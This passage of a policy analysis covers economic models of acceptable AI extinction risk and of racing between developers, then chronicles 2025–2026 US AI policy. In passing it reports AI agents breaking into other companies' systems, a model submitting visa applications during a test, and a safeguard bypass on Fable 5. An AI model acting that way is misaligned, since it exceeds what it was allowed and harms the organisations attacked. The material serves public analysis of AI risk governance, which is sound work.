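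| Curvature | Value of life after a tenfold gain | Acceptable risk, one period | Acceptable risk, Jones | Jones, if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln 10 = 8.3 | 28% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/10 = 6.9 | 13% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/200 = 6.495 | 8% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a curvature of 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become, so unlimited consumption would raise the acceptable risk in the one-period case only from 13% to 14%. Logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, has no such ceiling, so a promise of unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and economists usually assume a curvature above 1.

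The one-period case uses Jones's value of life, but at a curvature of 2 it gives 13% where he gets 4.9%. Most of the gap comes from what people would have without AI. In his model consumption grows by 2% a year anyway, which halves the risk worth taking for immediate unlimited consumption, from 14% to 7%. The rest comes from waiting, since consumption growing at 10% a year takes 23 years to increase tenfold. With logarithmic utility his figure is the higher one, because growth continues beyond a tenfold gain and the extra wealth still counts for something. (He uses a curvature of 1.01 for that row.)

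Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth would, because an extra year of life does not lose value the way an extra dollar does. If AI doubled the length of life in the one-period case, and people valued the later years as much as the earlier ones, success at a curvature of 2 would be worth 13.8 instead of 6.9, and the acceptable risk would rise to 57%. Jones discounts later years, so his figure is lower, but it still rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Someone who wants to justify a serious risk of extinction therefore needs to argue that AI will transform medicine, not just that it will increase growth.

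The results also depend on the size of the risk. In a simpler version of the model, society decides how long to run an AI that adds 10% to consumption each year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, it should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of about one in three. With a utility curvature of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should not start at all in either case.

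Jones compares building AI now with never building it, but Amodei and many others want to build it more slowly. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause and, after a coding error was fixed in August 2025, finds that some pause is best in certain cases. Adding a one-year wait to Jones's equations implies that, at a curvature of 2, a society facing a 4% risk should wait if that would lower the risk by as little as 0.12 percentage points. With logarithmic utility, the wait would have to lower it by 0.66 points. If AI would also halve mortality, the threshold at a curvature of 2 rises to 0.58 points, because AI could have saved some of the people who would die during the wait.

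These calculations leave out rivals. They also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people consider the risk of extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP.

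The calculation counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to future generations. Voters who care nothing about the distant future can therefore still have a reason to support this spending.

How much a government should spend depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, though Jones doubts that this was the right amount.

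He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small, the spending did little good, or both. With his central assumptions about effectiveness, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk falls below about 0.24%. That threshold lies between the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, although both estimates cover the period to 2100 and the threshold covers one decade.

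The weakest input is the effectiveness of safety research, because nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of it removes. If spending were one-fifth as effective as in the central case, the best amount to spend would be close to zero. A government could learn more about this by first funding a modest amount of research. This need not make a country lose its lead, unless it draws researchers and computers away from building better models.

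### Races between developers

Jones's models have a single decision-maker. When several developers race, each gains by building advanced AI first but shares the damage if something goes wrong, so all of them may take risks that none would take without rivals.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one of the earliest models of this problem. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill affects who wins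 much more than cutting corners does.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance is 50%. Adding a third team raises it to 67%. Keeping two teams but halving their enmity lowers it to zero, because neither team then minds losing enough to risk a disaster.

More competitors can make this race safer, but only if each team knows its own capability and not its rivals', and skill matters much more than risk-taking. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 1, where cutting corners does much more to help a team win, the same change raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%.

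Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows only its own and 42% when both know everything. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain. The results differ largely because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while these firms can keep responding to each other.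 A firm that can see its rival holding back has less reason to speed up. AI development takes years and companies watch one another closely, so the later model is probably the better guide to the effects of transparency.

Greater danger can also encourage restraint in that model. Firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high, while at intermediate levels either outcome can sustain itself. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that can end the risk by stopping development. They found that two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if each strongly trusts that the other is rational. With only moderate trust, the firms might stop at once or race until disaster.

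*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms in the race affects risk. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the industry's resources are divided among more firms, more of the total goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

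When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become worse than never reaching it. According to Dziuda, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), this is because a firm suffers from a catastrophe caused by a rival whether or not it joins the race. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% either way, the loss is 10 and winning is worth 1. A firm that stays out expects to lose 2. A firm that joins, with a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, expects to lose 2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.8. Joining is slightly better, though both outcomes are terrible. This plausibly explains why executives build the technology they warn about and ask for rules that would bind everyone.

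Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it also makes AGI safer because the firms can do more safety work, but with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that mergers could help in some circumstances, and so could adding a competitor if it is a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private firms to be more careful.

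They also expect that if a firm credibly promises to slow down, its rivals will slow down too. The economist Li Gan (2026) is less optimistic in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. When all the labs are about equally fast, rivals respond to one lab's slowdown by slowing down if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is small. In either case, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all labs.

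In Gan's main example, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, versus 6% under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. The 75% is an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so neither figure is a forecast. The example shows how much of the danger could come from competition if delay makes AI safer. If every lab published its findings at once, the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, since none could get ahead. But foreign rivals would receive the findings too, which Gan leaves out of the model.

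### A rule for slowing down

A country that slows down alone must weigh the safety it gains against the ground it may lose. Leaving lost growth aside, slowing down is worthwhile if

cut in catastrophe risk × loss from catastrophe > rise in the rival's chance of winning × loss from the rival winning.

Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and raise the rival's chance of winning by ten points. The slowdown is worthwhile if catastrophe is more than ten times as bad as the rival winning.

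On Jones's scale, where life today is worth 6 and death is worth 0, extinction lowers utility by 6, so by that ratio the slowdown is worthwhile only if the rival's victory lowers utility by less than 0.6. A permanent 45% fall in consumption lowers it by 0.6 with logarithmic utility, as does a 38% fall with a curvature of 2. A citizen who would give up half of all future consumption to avoid living under the rival's domination should therefore oppose this slowdown, while one who would give up only a quarter should support it.

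The case for giving up a lead is much stronger if the danger is extinction than if it is a terrible but survivable attack. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, the expected loss would be a tenth as large, and the slowdown would be worthwhile only if the rival's victory was no worse than a 6% fall in consumption. Counting future generations would widen the difference between the two cases.

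The rule also explains why an enormous potential loss may not stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that all sides suffer, so the loss cancels out of each side's decision about when to deploy. If a country's own restraint would not lower the risk, the left side of the rule is zero, however bad the catastrophe.

A country with a longer lead usually loses less by holding back, because its rival is less likely to catch up. In the two-country model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), nearly level countries are the most tempted to race, while a clear leader that fears catastrophe may choose to pause. The loss also depends on how the rival responds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, in which case a slowdown might raise the rival's chance of winning by less than ten percentage points.

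Under the rule so far, the rival's victory is bad but carries no risk of catastrophe. Suppose instead that AI built by the rival has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, while AI built by the country considering a slowdown has a 10% chance even after slowing down. The ten-point increase in the rival's chance of winning then adds 0.10 × (20% − 10%), or one percentage point, to the risk. That cancels the entire safety gain, so the slowdown is a mistake however bad the catastrophe would be.

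If the rival's AI had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, half the gain would remain, and catastrophe would have to be 20 times as bad as the rival winning safely. If both countries' systems were equally dangerous, it would still have to be ten times as bad. The result depends on how much more dangerous the rival's AI is, and the evidence on Chinese companies' safety testing does not settle that.

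Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, found a similar effect in a more detailed model in which both countries' systems are dangerous during development. The chance of global catastrophe was 80% in an unrestricted race. Two rules that made the leader's own development safer raised that chance to 97% and 87%, because they slowed the leader late in the process and let the follower catch up when both had very capable systems.

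If both countries slow down together, neither needs to fall behind, and the right side of the rule can fall to zero. Each would still be tempted to cheat, so an agreement depends on the other having time to respond. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months.

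With less time to respond, each country has to monitor the other more closely. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is close to what such an agreement could provide. The five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed would need much cheaper monitoring, or other commitments that made cheating less attractive.

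## What the White House said and did, 2025 to 2026

Officials in the Trump administration disagreed with one another, and technology companies lobbied for and against the same order, whereas in formal models each government has a single set of beliefs. Comparing the administration's statements with its actions shows which risks it took seriously enough to act on.

### Removing rules in 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Biden had used a Korean War-era law on defence production to make companies report safety-test results for their most powerful models, and the revocation ended that requirement. Three days later Trump ordered his officials to write a plan for keeping America dominant in AI. Vance presented the same policy to other governments in a speech in Paris that February.

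The administration kept more of Biden's safety work than its language suggested. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But CAISI continued to test models for dangerous abilities.

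In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told agencies to find and remove rules that held AI back. But it also asked CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and recommended research into understanding and controlling AI systems. So the administration already treated misuse as a security problem a year before the incidents of 2026.

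On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, arguing that companies could not compete under 50 different sets of rules. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had passed them. He also asked for a federal law to replace them, but until Congress passed one, a successful lawsuit would remove a state's rule without replacing it.

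### An order postponed, then signed

In 2026 the administration began building its own review process. On 5 May, CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several developers for access to their models before release, according to EY. Trump planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but called it off hours before the ceremony. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

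Accounts differ on what changed Trump's mind. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke to him in the day before the planned signing, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Semafor reported that the three men had persuaded the White House to drop the order, which OpenAI supported. Musk denied pressing for this, according to PYMNTS. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the reason was that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

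The reason Trump himself gave was about the order's drawbacks, not the size of the risk, so he could have given it even if he believed every warning about AI. Only the unnamed source's remark about "doomers" suggests that scepticism about the danger played a part.

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This early access is meant to let organisations such as power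 companies repair their systems before others get the model.

All of this is voluntary, and the order bars reading these provisions as authorising mandatory licences for new models. In a separate provision, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach, whereas Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) described the order as hands-off. The order was a real change from 2025, because the government now wanted to examine models before release, but it required very little compared with a licensing system. It was also narrow, because a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify for review even if it could help someone make a biological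 weapon or resisted human control.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration acted much more forcefully, sending Anthropic an export control directive to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive applied wherever they were, even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

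The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the method had revealed a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any trick.

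Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot compare its account with the government's evidence. But its objection to the standard is persuasive. Anthropic suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such tricks, so a government that withdrew a model whenever someone found a narrow one would stop nearly all releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law setting out a fair and transparent process.

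The Internet Governance Project argued that the directive did what the June order had promised not to do. The promise covered only the order's own review process, and the Commerce Department used its separate powers over exports, but a company still had to take its best models off the market until the government relented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

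The episode also complicates the argument that safety rules would make America lose its lead. Trump had put off a voluntary review because it might slow American companies down, and three weeks later his administration disabled two of the country's most capable models without warning. A company can plan for a fixed 30-day review but not for a sudden withdrawal, which also hurts customers who depend on the model.

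### The unpublished framework

Trump's June order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary review. On 4 August the White House discussed the design with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it.

Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. The government would hold it in a high-security environment, and the company's employees would have limited access during the review. If that last detail is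 right, the review could slow a company's research as well as its sales.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Although a voluntary American process could not have made Chinese companies submit theirs, American companies publish them too. Reviewing these models before release is especially valuable because nobody can recall them afterwards. Some open-weight developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

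People with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was creating a de facto licensing regime more arbitrary than Biden's. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), accepted that the government might need to keep some parts secret, but argued that a process known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies.

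Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer who had seen the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not apply to the deadlines, the definition of a covered model or the list of trusted partners.

### Trump's statements in September

On 10 September, two days after Coxon's resignation, a reporter asked Trump about human extinction as the president was leaving Dallas. Trump said he had no concerns about it. He worried instead that failing to "win AI" would leave the country "in a very bad position", Constantin reported. He said people considered a one-year lead over China "a lot".

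Three days later, at a golf tournament in Ireland, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, as Amodei had urged the day before, or face regulation. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," Trump answered, before complaining of "a lot of negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He added that "whoever wins with AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) treats the guardrails remark as an acknowledgement that some regulation was needed, though he offered no specifics. Trump said only that guardrails were possible, not that he would introduce them.

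His officials sounded more concerned. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said he expected meetings that week on what to do next and thought the president wanted to hear from worried members of Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to bring the industry's leaders together for "one big meeting", which took place 16 days later.

Meanwhile, Trump had called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026), Gold quoted the phrase on 25 September and contrasted it with the position of other governments and even of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. On the morning of the meeting, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026).

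### The Joint Commitment

A few hours later, Trump announced an AI safety agreement signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (Some later accounts list SpaceX instead of xAI.) The companies had signed it as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

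The companies promised to take four steps:

1. Adopt internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team enough authority to make those controls work.
3. Have independent auditors assess whether the systems work as their designers intended.
4. Have an independent committee of the company's board review reports on its progress.

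The second step addressed a real weakness, because a safety team is of little use if executives can overrule it to meet a deadline. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the announcement, that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes bring a case for deceiving consumers against a company that breaks a public promise. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the FTC. The main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, so it is much better suited to misuse than to an AI agent that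 attacks a company when nobody told it to.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, thought the agreement was in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but left questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the agreement legally binding, although Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

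### The promised board and the task force

At the same event, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders were FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

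It is unclear whether the task force replaced the board, since ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) did not connect the two. Trump had described the board as a body to police AI companies, whereas the task force coordinates federal policy, reports to him and his chief of staff, and is meant to keep America in the lead. An official who must both promote an industry and check its safety may hesitate to announce bad news about it.

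The task force acted before its first official meeting. A State Department spokesman said one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during a test. This prompted the task force's first "action", Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

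On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Michael took charge of building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

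The Joint Commitment had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 3 December, after a meeting with the task force, the White House published some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold the first review by its board committee. The promises are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire an auditor by the December deadline and still have no audit results a year later.

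### The response to the cryptography findings

The government's most urgent warning about AI came on 2 December, when three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Investors saw a contradiction. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies coordinated their statements to calm the markets. The notices are compatible because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method becomes available.

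The NSA urged organisations to move immediately to newer standards, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supported the call. Anthropic and OpenAI had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. This is the best example so far of voluntary cooperation working, but the companies had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, because the weaknesses also endangered their own systems and reporting them did not require holding back a product.

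The officials asked nothing new of the companies building the models and told everyone else to strengthen their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of resilience. It makes sense here because replacement standards already existed, but defenders won't always have a replacement ready.

### What connected words and policy

Three accounts could plausibly explain how the administration's statements relate to its policy. The first is that the administration blocked binding rules by dismissing the danger. The second is that officials acted on security risks while dismissing the risk of extinction. The third is that incidents and discoveries changed policy regardless of what anyone said. The table matches each event of 2026 to the account that fits it best.

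| Event | Account that fits best | What links them |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May, signing called off | Dismissal | Trump's stated reason, though it concerned China |
| 2 June, Order 14409 | Security risks | The order's text |
| 12 June, export restriction | Security risks | Anthropic's understanding of an unexplained letter |
| August, review framework | Security risks | The deadline and terms of the June order |
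| 29 September, Joint Commitment | Incidents | Sequence, and wording that matches the incidents |
| October, warning about late reports | Incidents | Gold's report that the visa applications prompted it |
| 2 December, encryption warning | Incidents | The agencies' own explanation |
| 3 December, audit deadlines | None clearly | Sequence only |

Every federal safety measure for frontier developers was voluntary except the export restriction, as we would expect if the White House had dismissed the risk. But Trump's remarks in September cannot have caused this, because he had ruled out licences in June and had opposed such rules since January 2025. The events also don't show that scepticism about the risk was decisive, since a president who feared extinction but feared China more might have signed the same order. The administration was also willing to bind companies for other purposes, and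 in November it restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

The security explanation has better evidence because the documents state their purpose. The June order is about hacking and gives the NSA the central role. By autumn, however, the White House's security concerns had begun to overlap with the fears Trump had dismissed. The promise to stop models from hacking "in unintended ways" is about misalignment, and the part of the science advisers' report on model control probably is too. The White House had begun to address an early step in the argument that people could lose control of AI, without accepting its conclusion.

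Incidents clearly prompted the October and December warnings, but the evidence that they drove action in the summer is weaker. The August meeting came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, but officials were already due to finish the framework by 1 August, and its reported terms closely follow the June order. No such deadline explains the Joint Commitment. It followed the incidents, Amodei's call for a slowdown and Johnson's call for a meeting, and came five weeks before the midterm elections, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

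The companies' wishes may explain as much as any of these factors. Zuckerberg reportedly helped stop the order in May, and in September Trump called him forward to explain the Joint Commitment to reporters. Like Huang, he had played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, which is roughly what the agreement provides for. Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown but did not get one.

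Most likely, incidents influenced which problems officials took up and when, while Trump's dislike of regulation limited what they did about them. The deadlines of the next two months will test this. If a company fails to hire an auditor or hides another break-in, the task force will have to either ask for binding powers or accept that companies face no penalty for ignoring its warnings.

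## Whether Congress, the states and voters followed

A president can bind companies only with powers that Congress has granted, so a general duty to test or audit frontier models would need a new law. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. That suited Trump, but few members repeated his claim that the danger is a hoax. His argument about China persuaded more of them. Three large states passed safety laws he had tried to discourage.

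### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Administration officials and large technology companies supported the moratorium. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him but then withdrew her support because she thought it would not protect children and musicians well enough. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

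Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Cruz voted for removal too, because once the compromise had collapsed, its supporters gained nothing by defending it. The vote was also about who should regulate AI, not whether it could cause a catastrophe. But it showed that the Senate would not override state laws while Congress had nothing to replace them with. Trump's December 2025 order tried to restrain the states without Congress.

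### The bills of 2026

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that combined safety requirements for large AI developers with a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they handle the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

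In return, states would give up some of their power over AI for three years. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the clause, which covers any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

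Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed pre-emption. Their objection has some force even if the federal rules were at first as strict as the state ones. AI could change a lot in three years, and a state that spotted a new danger in how companies train models could not act on it until the three-year pre-emption clause expired.

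On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of the draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports, and it keeps the aim of a uniform national standard. Obernolte argued that "clear rules of the road" would help the United States remain the leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He shares Trump's goal of staying ahead in AI but disagrees about how safety rules would affect it.

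Other members proposed different rules and different overseers.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement | Who would be in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits, risk plans and incident reports | Commerce Department |
| Risk evaluation bill | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | A federal programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Energy Department |
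| AI Safety Board bill | Mark Warner (D), Brian Schatz (D) | Government access 45 days before release, and enforceable standards | A new board in the Commerce Department |
| House "kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | A way for people to shut a model down | Homeland Security, which could order shutdowns |
| Senate "kill switch" bill | John Kennedy (R) | The same | The companies |

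Hawley and Blumenthal's bill dates from 2025, but the incidents of summer 2026 gave them a new argument for it. They wrote to congressional leaders that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to computer networks, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley was glad that the administration was already doing some testing informally, but he wanted a law to make sure it continued.

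### Cruz's objection to Warner's bill

On 29 September, while Trump had lunch with the AI executives, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it by objecting, and Cruz objected.

Warner's bill was much stricter than Trump's June order, under which developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that frontier developers would have had to give the safety board access at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place, and report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner said he had made the bill as simple as possible because a failure on safety could make work on jobs and liability pointless.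 Schatz asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

Cruz said he shared the concern about AI safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China and warned against legislating hastily.

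Some of this is persuasive, since Warner's bill did not yet have a number and a board that can set binding technical standards for an industry deserves a committee hearing. But Cruz's own committee could have held one. His talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were at a standstill that same day, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a text.

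The episode shows little about how many senators supported Warner, because no other senator had to vote. But it shows that a senator could block mandatory rules without calling the danger imaginary.

### Which of Trump's arguments spread

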